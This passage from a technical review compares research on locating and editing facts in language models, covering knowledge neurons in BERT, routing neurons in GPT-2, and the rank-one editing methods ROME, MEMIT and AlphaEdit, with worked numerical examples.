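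Dai and colleagues do not report how often suppression or amplification changed BERT's top answer. *Truth Neurons* (2025) reports changes in both probability and accuracy for a related question. It studies neurons that favour true over false answers in general, and tests them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Suppressing these neurons reduced the probability of correct answers by 22.10% on average. In the smaller models, average accuracy fell to 54.25%, which the researchers describe as a degradation of 10.49%. Some answers therefore changed, but the reported drop in accuracy was much smaller than the drop in probability.

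### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues used grammar to test whether suppression changes BERT's choices. They took sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". Grammar is a cleaner test than facts in one respect, because the wrong answer is a single known word, whereas a false capital could be any of thousands of cities.

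The two number neurons found in BERT were consistent across 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun, each placed in 1,000 sentence frames. The plural neuron appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and the singular neuron for most of those with "this" or "that", and neither appeared for the opposite number.

The search found neuron 1835 in layer 11 in about 90% of the singular combinations, but also in 3% of those with "these". When Niu and colleagues suppressed it, the effects did not separate singular words from plural ones, so they left it out. A neuron can therefore pass the attribution filter repeatedly without having the effect that its selection suggests.

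They then suppressed the two remaining neurons separately and measured the probabilities of 24 words that can stand before a noun. Suppressing the plural neuron made every plural word significantly less probable and most singular words more probable. Words that go with either singular or plural nouns, such as "the" and "my", changed little. The effect extended to words not used in the search, including "several", "both" and "every". Suppressing the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect in the opposite direction.

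To calculate relative change, Niu and colleagues divide by the smaller of the two probabilities, while Dai and colleagues divide by the original one. On Niu and colleagues' scale, the fall from 0.60 to 0.426 is −41% and a halving is −100%. The same decrease therefore looks larger on their graphs than it would on Dai and colleagues'.

To see whether the shifts changed BERT's choices, the researchers counted how often it still gave the grammatical determiner a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

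| Type of sentence | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Regular noun | 100% | 94.8% |
| Irregular noun | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Adjective before a regular noun | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective before an irregular noun | 97.4% | 95.4% |

The largest drop was 5.2 percentage points, so at least 94% of the choices were still correct in every test. The intervention shifted the probabilities reliably across many sentences, which made the effect statistically significant, but the practical effect was small because the shifts were rarely large enough to reverse the order of the probabilities.

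### Word association or knowledge?

Suppressing the plural neuron also significantly lowered the probability of "scattered". This word occurs more often with plural nouns, but grammar doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues found smaller shifts of the same kind for "any", "all" and "unified". They reason that suppressing a neuron that encoded the grammatical rule should not affect these words, whereas suppressing one that encoded which words tend to occur together would.

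They combine this with the small number of reversed choices. If a change in probability is meant to show how much knowledge a neuron holds, it is poor evidence when the model's choice stays the same. They conclude that the neurons hold "token expression patterns", or regularities about which words appear together, and that the rest of the model determines the final choice. They extend this conclusion to facts because the same procedure also finds the neurons for facts, in the same upper layers of BERT and with similar attribution patterns. They also cite the low reliability of neuron edits on factual benchmarks.

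Defenders of the original view can reasonably object to the argument from reversed choices. Whether a choice reverses depends on its initial margin as well as the size of the intervention's effect, and BERT was almost always right about determiners to begin with. If BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.40 and "that" 0.001, a 29% fall leaves "those" at 0.284, still 284 times as probable as "that". Suppressing a neuron that carried much of the information about grammatical number could therefore leave the choice unchanged. Niu and colleagues also suppressed only one neuron at a time, while Dai and colleagues select about four per fact and note that relations with more widely distributed neurons would require changes to more of them.

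The argument from shared machinery is even weaker. Attribution finds neurons that raise the probability of whatever answer the experimenter specifies, so we can't infer from its success with grammar what the neurons selected for "Dublin" encode.

The case of "scattered" is harder to explain. The defender can say that BERT learned everything from the words that occur together in its training text, so a neuron for plurality would naturally extend to words that usually describe several things. This reply gives up part of the original claim, because it is misleading to say that a neuron contains knowledge of a rule if its influence follows how often words occur together even where the rule doesn't apply.

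For facts, Dai and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest association account. They ranked web texts mentioning both Ireland and Dublin by how strongly each activated the fact's two knowledge neurons. "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" had an average activation of 5.77. A sentence calling Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland had 1.27, and one about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city had −0.30. All of these texts contain both names, so co-occurrence alone cannot explain the difference.

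A richer word association could still explain how the texts rank by activation. The most activating texts all contain the word "capital", and a neuron that responds to "capital" near the name of a country would produce the same ranking. Dai and colleagues also show only the two highest and two lowest texts for each of three facts.

Niu and colleagues are therefore right that suppression doesn't show that a fact is stored in its knowledge neurons, but their experiment doesn't show that it is stored elsewhere. A more decisive test would use facts where the model only slightly prefers the correct answer to the runner-up. If suppression often reversed those answers without affecting merely associated words, it would be easier to defend calling these "knowledge" neurons.

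### When zeroing raises the correct answer

In one experiment, zeroing the highest-scoring neurons made the correct answer more likely on average. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh ranked the layer's 3,072 neurons by integrated gradients and zeroed the top 20. The correct answer's probability rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose by 0.3 to 24.3 points on 17 prompts, hardly changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one.

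The neurons were also much the same from prompt to prompt. Eight of them each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Balogh argues that neurons that store particular facts should differ from one answer to another. He proposes that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", and that zeroing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied. On his account, they are routing neurons, which adjust the prediction without storing the fact.

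Two further experiments support the same conclusion. For five pairs of countries, Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about the other's. This raised the probability of the first country's capital by less than 0.02 percentage points. He also added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons in the layer that he does not class as routing neurons, to see whether these alone favoured the right answer. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 of 160 factual prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. Most of the successes were phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where the answer is "second".

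Earlier studies of output vectors make it plausible that zeroing neurons in the last layer would raise an answer's probability. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes late-layer neurons that raise the probability of a group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others that lower the probability of a group, such as tokens containing an open parenthesis. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) compares 11 models and reports that neurons that raise probabilities are most common about 85% of the way through the layers, but are outnumbered in the final layers by neurons that lower them. Zeroing neurons in the last layer is therefore more likely to remove ones that lower the answer's probability.

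The direction of Balogh's result is still puzzling, because a positive attribution score means that zeroing that neuron alone lowers the correct answer's probability. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could raise the probability only if their interactions reversed their separate effects. Alternatively, Balogh may have ranked neurons by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, which would include neurons that lower the correct answer's probability. He does not say which ranking he used.

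He also selected neurons differently from Dai and colleagues, which affects the comparison. He took a fixed 20 neurons for each prompt, all from one layer, and doesn't describe keeping only those that recur across rewordings. In BERT, facts with different relations rarely share knowledge neurons, so neurons recur much less there than he found in GPT-2 Small.

Balogh's result comes from a single-author study of one layer of a small model, GPT-2 Small, with 20 prompts for the main test. He found no comparable routing structure in the model's other 11 layers. He did not test BERT and leaves open whether its knowledge neurons store facts or also do routing. His result is a good reason not to assume that a high attribution score marks a stored fact, but it doesn't overturn the BERT measurements.

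### Larger models

Suppression also lowers the correct answer's probability in larger models, usually with more neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* repeats the test on ParaRel facts with Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, choosing neurons with a modified form of integrated gradients. The probability fell by about 45% in relative terms, more than in BERT, but the list for a single fact could include 20 or more neurons. Zeroing one neuron lowered the probability by about 20%.

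The researchers compared neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to re-describe a layer's activity using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Zeroing the selected features lowered the correct answer's probability by about 85%, and zeroing a single feature lowered it by about 60%. The researchers attribute the difference between neurons and features to neurons that respond to several unrelated facts, so that no short list of neurons represents one fact alone. Part of the difference may come from how they remove a feature. They rebuild the layer's activity from the remaining features, and any error in the rebuilding can also lower the probability.

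Niu and colleagues found that suppressing GPT-2's neurons for singular or plural verbs significantly lowered the probability of those verbs. The effect was weaker in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, and they attributed this to each neuron having a smaller share of the total influence.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* gives a rough idea of how many neurons an experimenter must suppress to change a model's answers on legal tasks. In Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to fall when the researchers suppressed somewhere between 10 and 100 of the highest-scoring neurons. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell sharply between 100 and 1,000. These numbers are well above four, but they don't carry over directly to single facts because the neurons support a whole task.

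Redundancy could explain why an answer survives the loss of a few neurons. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the representation of her name through only some of the layers. In the skipped layers, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers for that fact.

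A minimal set usually contained several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set that was sufficient on its own, typically longer and reaching deeper into the model. Disabling neurons in one set of layers may therefore leave another set intact. This may explain the suppression results, but the evidence is indirect, because Hochman and colleagues worked with whole layers at the position of the subject's name, whereas Dai and colleagues suppressed neurons at the position of the answer.

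### Strengths other than zero and two

Doubling is an arbitrary choice, and its effect depends on how active the neuron already is. If raising a neuron's activation by 1 adds 0.05 to the correct answer's probability, doubling an activation of 2 adds 0.10, but doubling an activation of 0.02 adds only 0.001. Doubling a negative activation makes it more negative, which most people would not call amplifying the neuron.

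Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, avoided this problem by adding a fixed amount to the activation instead of multiplying it. They changed the activations of randomly chosen neurons by amounts from −10 to +10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the correct answer's probability. They did this for two versions of BERT and five larger models, up to Llama2-70B, on factual prompts that the models already answered correctly.

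For small shifts in a neuron's activation, the probability usually changed almost linearly. Zhao and colleagues called a neuron linear if the correlation between activation and probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. 92% of the sampled neurons were linear in BERT-base and 97% in Llama2-7B, but only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The relationship became less linear as the shifts grew. Near-linearity is consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that zeroing and doubling had average effects of similar size, although Zhao and colleagues' randomly chosen neurons may not behave like the few with the highest attribution scores.

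Increasing a neuron's activation raised the correct answer's probability for about half of the neurons in each model and lowered it for the rest. An editor who only amplifies helpful neurons therefore ignores half of the available adjustments. Zhao and colleagues chose 1, 4 or 16 neurons in Llama2-7B for each prompt and shifted their activations by up to 1. Their method, which turns helpful neurons up and harmful ones down, raised the correct answer's probability more than choosing neurons by integrated gradients did.

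The correlation between attribution scores and each neuron's measured slope, the change in probability per unit of activation, was 0.74 in BERT-base and 0.54 in Llama2-7B. Some mismatch is expected because the attribution score multiplies slope by activation, so a sensitive neuron that is nearly inactive gets a low score. The neurons with the highest scores are therefore not always the ones an experimenter can use to change the answer most.

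In Llama2-7B, changing a single random neuron had very little effect. Zhao and colleagues also shifted groups of neurons by up to 0.5, each in its helpful direction, and saw substantial changes only with more than 1,024 neurons. As the groups grew, the combined effect became harder to predict from the individual slopes, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons.

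Stronger amplification eventually does harm. *IRCAN* (2024) studies neurons that help a model follow its prompt when the prompt conflicts with something the model has memorized. Amplifying 14 of these neurons in LLaMA-2-7B improved accuracy on one test of such conflicts as the strength increased to about 7, but accuracy declined beyond that. The researchers suggest that excessive amplification makes the output uncontrollable or damages the model's other abilities.

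Doubling can change a model's answer when the model is almost as likely to give a different one. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports doubling ten neurons in Qwen3-4B that influence whether the model corrects a false premise in a question. Corrections rose from 22 to 36 on 50 prompts that the researchers had not used to find the neurons, and from 98 to 126 on 200 TruthfulQA questions. The unmodified model corrected about half of the false premises, so many of its responses were probably near the point where a moderate shift in probability changes the answer.

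## Can rewriting output weights replace one fact with another?

Zeroing or doubling a neuron's activation only scales its output vector, so making BERT answer "Cork" instead of "Dublin" requires adding information about Cork to the weights. Dai and colleagues did this by adding the new answer's embedding to the output vectors of the old fact's knowledge neurons, and the new answer became BERT's top prediction in about a third of their tests. ROME also rewrites MLP output weights, but it calculates one change for a whole layer and locates the fact at the subject's name instead of at the blank.

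### Writing the new answer into the neurons

Dai and colleagues choose the neurons to edit by running the attribution procedure on the old fact, not the new one. To protect other facts with the same relation, they then drop every neuron that the procedure also selects for at least 10% of those facts. ParaRel averages about 816 facts per relation, so a typical cut-off is about 82 facts.

This filter probably removes about one neuron per fact. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, but that average could be at most 0.41 if all 4.13 neurons of a typical fact were below the 10% limit. Dai and colleagues report editing about four neurons per fact, but they don't explain whether they replaced the removed neurons with lower-scoring ones.

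The last step changes the output vector of each remaining neuron:

new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

Here t is the embedding of "Dublin" and t′ is the embedding of "Cork". The edit leaves the rest of the neuron's original output vector unchanged.

To test the method, Dai and colleagues sampled ten facts that BERT had learned for each relation. For each fact, they picked a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. As a control, they made the same change to an equal number of random neurons.

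| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The new answer became the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |

The experiment covered 34 relations, presumably with 340 edits in total. If so, BERT gave the intended answer after about 117 edits, the original answer after 175, and some other answer after 48. Dai and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and suggest that editing more of the top neurons would raise the success rate.

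### Why the effect depends on activation

A short calculation helps to explain these results. Let A be the sum of the edited neurons' activations at the blank. The edit then adds A(8t′ − t) to the running state. Suppose that this addition reaches the end of the model unchanged. The final comparison with a token's embedding w gives that token a raw score, or logit, before BERT converts the scores into probabilities. The edit changes that logit by

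A(8 t′·w − t·w)

Each dot product measures how much two embeddings overlap. For "Cork", w is t′, so the first term is large and the logit rises if A is positive. For "Dublin", the change is A(8 t′·t − t·t), which can also be positive. If both embeddings have length 1 and their overlap is 0.5, the logit of "Cork" rises by 7.5A and that of "Dublin" by 3A. The logit of "Dublin" still rises because subtracting the old embedding once doesn't cancel what "Dublin" gains from its similarity to "Cork".

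The next table applies this to the earlier invented probabilities of 0.62 for Dublin, 0.03 for Cork and 0.10 for Belfast. The starting logits are the natural logarithms of those probabilities. Belfast's embedding has an assumed overlap of 0.8 with Cork's and 0.5 with Dublin's, so its logit rises by 5.9A.

| Total activation A | Dublin | Cork | Belfast | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.48 | −3.51 | −2.30 | Dublin |
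| 0.3 | 0.42 | −1.26 | −0.53 | Dublin |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 1.74 | 1.83 | Belfast |
| 1.0 | 2.52 | 3.99 | 3.60 | Cork |

The same edit can therefore fail, produce a third answer or succeed, depending only on how active the neurons are. A negative total would push the answer the wrong way. These effects may partly explain why half of the real edits left the answer unchanged and 14% produced an unintended one, although Dai and colleagues don't analyse the failures.

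The calculation leaves out how later blocks transform the addition before it reaches the output, and how BERT processes and normalizes the final state before comparing it with the embeddings. It also omits that changing a neuron in one layer can alter the activation of an edited neuron in a higher layer. The calculation is most useful for showing which prompts an edit is likely to affect.

Activation also determines an edit's side effects. Knowledge neurons were about 25 times as active on web texts containing both the subject and the answer as on texts chosen for the subject alone, so an edit should change their output about 25 times as much on the first group. This ratio is rough because Dai and colleagues may have recorded the activations before applying GELU. Some of the values they report are below −0.17, the lowest GELU can produce.

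Within the first group, an edit can still affect sentences that do not state the fact. For example, the two neurons for Ireland's capital were active on the sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination, at about a fifth of their level on one calling it the capital. With "Dublin" masked in the destination sentence, the edit would still push the model somewhat towards "Cork", although changing a country's capital shouldn't change its most iconic destination.

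The formula also weakens the comparison with random neurons. It only requires a neuron to be active at the blank, whether or not the neuron held the old fact, and most randomly chosen neurons are probably close to inactive there. Neurons that are highly active on all text would have been a stricter control. Editing those might well have produced the new answer too, while also pushing BERT towards it on every other prompt. The success rate shows that a new answer can be written into knowledge neurons, but it doesn't show that the old answer was stored there.

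### Causal tracing

ROME is based on a different method of locating facts, called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues used it to find which internal states carry a fact from the subject's name to the answer in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

The first run is normal, and the researchers save all the internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which hides the subject of the sentence and makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved state at a chosen layer and token position. If this recovers much of the probability of "Seattle", that state must carry information the model uses to answer.

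Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. To compare MLP and attention modules, they restored the outputs of one kind across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

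From this, they proposed that the middle MLP layers use the subject's name to retrieve its properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the needed property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, and they chose layer 18 for their edits in GPT-2 XL.

When Meng and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the same prompts, the scores were scattered, with no clear peak at the subject's last token or in the middle MLP layers. They scored whole states and module outputs instead of single neurons, so the result doesn't directly test how Dai and colleagues selected neurons. But it does suggest that different methods of locating a fact can lead an editor to different parts of the model.

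### How ROME inserts a fact

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a single memory that maps a key k to a value Wk. The key is the full list of activations in the layer at one token position (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL), and the value is the vector that the layer writes. ROME changes W so that the subject's key produces a new value.

To obtain the key k\*, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and record the activations at the name's last token. They average over texts with different random openings because the activations depend on what comes before the name. The texts do not mention the relation, so the key represents Ireland rather than its capital. The last token is not always the best choice. In causal tracing, the decisive token for the developer of "Windows Media Player" was "Windows".

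The value v\* must encode the rest of the fact. To find it, the method substitutes a vector z for the layer's output at the subject's last token and adjusts z by gradient descent, for up to 20 steps, until the model gives the new answer to the prompt. A second term in the objective penalizes any change in the model's original predictions for what follows "Ireland is a". This is meant to keep an edit to Ireland's capital from also changing what kind of thing the model classifies Ireland as.

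Rewriting output weights doesn't always replace one fact with another. After an edit naming Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The search for v\* changes no weights and only finds an output that would have the desired effect.

What remains is to change W so that it maps k\* to v\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible. Let K hold the keys for everything the layer already remembers, and V the matching values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit of WK to V, which means that

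WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the same memories as well as it can, but must also satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a standard technique for constrained minimization, gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown values V. With C = KKᵀ, the result is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

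The numerator of Λ is the wanted value minus the layer's current value. The denominator scales the update so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. The update is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which makes a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

The matrix C records how strongly the layer's neurons fire on ordinary text, and which of them fire together. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model has memorized, so Meng and colleagues estimate C, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 activation vectors collected while GPT-2 XL reads Wikipedia articles. The constant cancels in the formula. For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by the fraction

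(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

of the change it makes for k\*. Without C, this fraction would depend on the plain overlap between the two keys, and neurons that are active on nearly all text would make every subject look similar to Ireland. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives such neurons less weight. The whole edit takes about two seconds on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME's exact condition suits one fact at a time. For thousands of facts, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which minimizes the combined error on old and new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents this as the main difference between the two objectives, because ROME demands the new value exactly while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the changes wanted in their values, the update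 for one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the estimated C multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old memories count. MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It starts at layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the required change. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remainder, and so on up to layer 8. Each layer therefore contributes roughly the same amount, and none has to change much.

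*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update to directions that the preserved facts do not use. It finds these directions from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and builds a projection matrix P that removes all other directions from the update Δ. If K₀ holds those keys, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the edited layer should return the same values for them as before.

The protection is approximate. The preserved keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures this use, is at most 0.01. A fact outside the sample is protected only if its key resembles the sampled ones. For a series of edits, another term in the objective protects the facts that earlier edits inserted.

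### Both edits are rank-one

The neuron edit has the same algebraic form as ROME, although it doesn't look like a matrix method. The comparison below is this report's own, derived from the two formulas with invented numbers.

Consider a layer with four neurons and a running state of two numbers, and write the output vectors as the columns of W. The embedding of "Dublin" is t = (1, 0) and that of "Cork" is t′ = (0, 1), so a neuron edit adds 8t′ − t = (−1, 8) to each selected output vector. If the selected neurons are the second and fourth, the change to W is

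| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number of the state | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second number of the state | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

This matrix is the column (−1, 8) multiplied by the row (0, 1, 0, 1). The row acts as a key, marking selected neurons with 1 and all others with 0. The neuron edit is therefore a rank-one update within each layer. Knowledge neurons for one fact often lie in different layers. For Ireland's capital they lie in two, so the edit consists of two rank-one updates that each change a single column.

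Now suppose that the neurons have activations (4, 1, 0, 1) on the edited prompt. The neuron edit changes the layer's output by (1 + 1) × (−1, 8) = (−2, 16). To compare only the keys, let ROME aim for the same change at the same position. Neuron 1 is strongly active on much other text, so let C have 8, 1, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1, 0, 1), the denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 4, and ROME's change to W is

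| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number of the state | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Second number of the state | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The two edits have the same effect on the edited prompt, but they differ on others.

| Activations on the prompt | Change from the neuron edit | Change from ROME |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0, 1), the edited prompt | (−2, 16) | (−2, 16) |
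| (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−2, 16) | (−1, 8) |
| (3, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.75, 6) |

The neuron edit doesn't distinguish the first prompt from the second because it doesn't use neuron 1. It doesn't change the output for the third prompt, where neither selected neuron is active, whereas ROME changes that output slightly through neuron 1. Neither kind of key is better in every case, but with 6,400 neurons instead of four, ROME has far more information for distinguishing one subject from another.

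MEMIT and AlphaEdit follow the same pattern when they insert one fact into one layer. MEMIT's row is then ROME's row times a constant, and its update makes slightly less than the full change. AlphaEdit's row is the part of the key that remains after the projection, Pk\*. In all three methods, the row protects other facts by giving less weight to directions that ordinary text or known facts use heavily. Dai and colleagues' 10% filter does this more crudely, because it keeps or drops whole neurons and counts only facts with the same relation.

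| | Neuron edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Key | a few selected neurons, all with equal weight | all the layer's neurons, weighted by k\* and C⁻¹ |
| Value | 8t′ − t, taken from the vocabulary | a vector optimized for the particular fact |
| Size of the change | depends on how active the neurons happen to be | set so that k\* produces exactly v\* |
| Layer | wherever the selected neurons are, mostly near the top in BERT | one middle layer |
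| Position where the key is read | the blank | the last token of the subject |

The differences in value and layer are related. Writing a word embedding makes sense near the top of the model, where little processing remains before the comparison with the vocabulary. After layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, 29 layers remain, and attention has to carry the information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Optimization can find a vector that still produces the intended output after this processing, but there is no particular reason to expect a word embedding to do so.

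The position determines what triggers the edit. At the blank, BERT can combine subject and relation, so a neuron there can activate for "capital of Ireland" but not for "language of Ireland". ROME's key represents only the subject, so its update writes the new value whenever a text mentions Ireland, whatever the question. Later attention modules then have to select the capital when the prompt requires it. This is consistent with Cao, Wang and Schütze's 2026 finding that attention modules did most to promote the new answer after successful edits.

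These differences come from the published methods and aren't inherent to editing neurons. A method that edits only a few neurons could still optimize the vector it adds to their output weights, or choose neurons at the subject's name.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Attribution and causal tracing both rest on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME at many combinations of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. On average, edits at the subject's last token worked best, and generalization peaked at layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had identified.

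In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared causal tracing and editing for each fact separately, because an average over many facts can hide mismatches for individual ones. They used 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, whereas ROME and MEMIT usually edit within layers 4 to 9.

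For each fact, Hase and colleagues applied ROME at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.03 to 0.95, for instance, scores 0.92/0.97, or about 95%. They then checked whether a fact was easier to edit in layers where its tracing effect was strong.

The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success each piece of information could explain.

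| Known before the edit | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Strength of the tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer receives the edit | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

This contrast arises partly because ROME works so well. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failure of edits at the last layer. The conclusion doesn't depend on that score alone, because the researchers got similar results when they measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, the zsRE questions or a locating method that zeroes representations.

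Inserting a false fact might also be the wrong test, since a new answer need not be stored where the old one was. Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks closer to causal tracing, including erasing the original fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. They tried MEMIT and fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by further training, as well. Taking the tracing effect into account explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. The relationship was clearest in the noisy-subject task, which copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use.

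Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the model would otherwise have added in another. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but extends it to other layers. In 2026, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg reported that several alternative sets of layers were each sufficient for recalling a fact. This redundancy makes Hase and colleagues' suggestion more plausible, although the 2026 study did not edit any weights.

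A practical way to choose where to edit is to try the method at several layers on a sample of facts and use the layer that performs best on average. In these experiments, an early-to-middle MLP layer was a better choice than the layer that causal tracing indicated for the individual fact. Causal tracing still has some use, since it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other positions.

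The finding matters for knowledge neurons too, because researchers often treat a successful intervention as proof that they have found where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues' work as an example. If an edit can succeed where the fact isn't stored, its success is weak evidence of where the fact is stored. However, Hase and colleagues compared whole layers and did not test attribution scores for single neurons. A comparable experiment for neurons would edit both high-scoring and low-scoring ones that have similar activations at the blank.

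Hase and colleagues conclude that knowing more about how a model works may not always show researchers how to change what it does. Niu and colleagues accept the result about causal traces but reject this wider conclusion. They argue that current methods rest on an incomplete understanding of models, so the failure of these methods is not evidence that a more complete understanding would also fail.

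Their own traces did not consistently show a division between MLP layers at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt. The division disappeared for grammatical agreement and was missing for many facts. They also point out that ROME is based on a two-stage account of recall, MLP layers followed by attention, yet changes only MLP weights. They expect better control from methods that examine the whole circuit, meaning all the modules that together produce an answer.

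The two positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Hase and colleagues say only that understanding a model may not always help with editing it, and they think interpretability research will probably improve editing at some point. Niu and colleagues offer no circuit-based editing method that outperforms ROME, so their claim is a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to use circuit analysis to choose different places to edit for different facts, then check whether those edits work better than edits at one fixed layer.

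## Can clearing neurons erase a fact or a whole relation?

Clearing a neuron means setting its output vector to zero, so it adds nothing to the running state on any text. Dai and colleagues cleared 20 neurons in BERT for each of four relations that often involve personal information, such as place of birth. The typical probability of the correct answer fell by more than half for three relations and by about a quarter for the fourth. These drops don't show that BERT could no longer give the answers. Later experiments found that other prompts can still elicit information after clearing.

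### Twenty neurons per relation

To erase a relation, Dai and colleagues found the knowledge neurons of every fact with that relation, counted how many facts each neuron appeared in, and cleared the 20 most frequent neurons. When replacing single facts, they instead dropped widely shared neurons to protect the relation's other facts.

The table gives the perplexities they reported and the typical probability of the correct answer, which is 1 divided by the perplexity.

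| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Typical probability of the answer | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 0.07% → 0.03% | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 3.6% → 2.6% | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 0.04% → 0.02% | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 1.7% → 0.7% | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

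BERT seems to have stored little about people's places of birth and occupations even before clearing. Assigning equal probability to 1,000 cities, one of them correct, would give a perplexity of 1,000, which is better than BERT's initial 1,450 for place of birth. BERT may still have predicted some birthplaces well, because a minority of correct answers with extremely low probabilities can push the average up. A developer would want to erase the well-predicted birthplaces, but Dai and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

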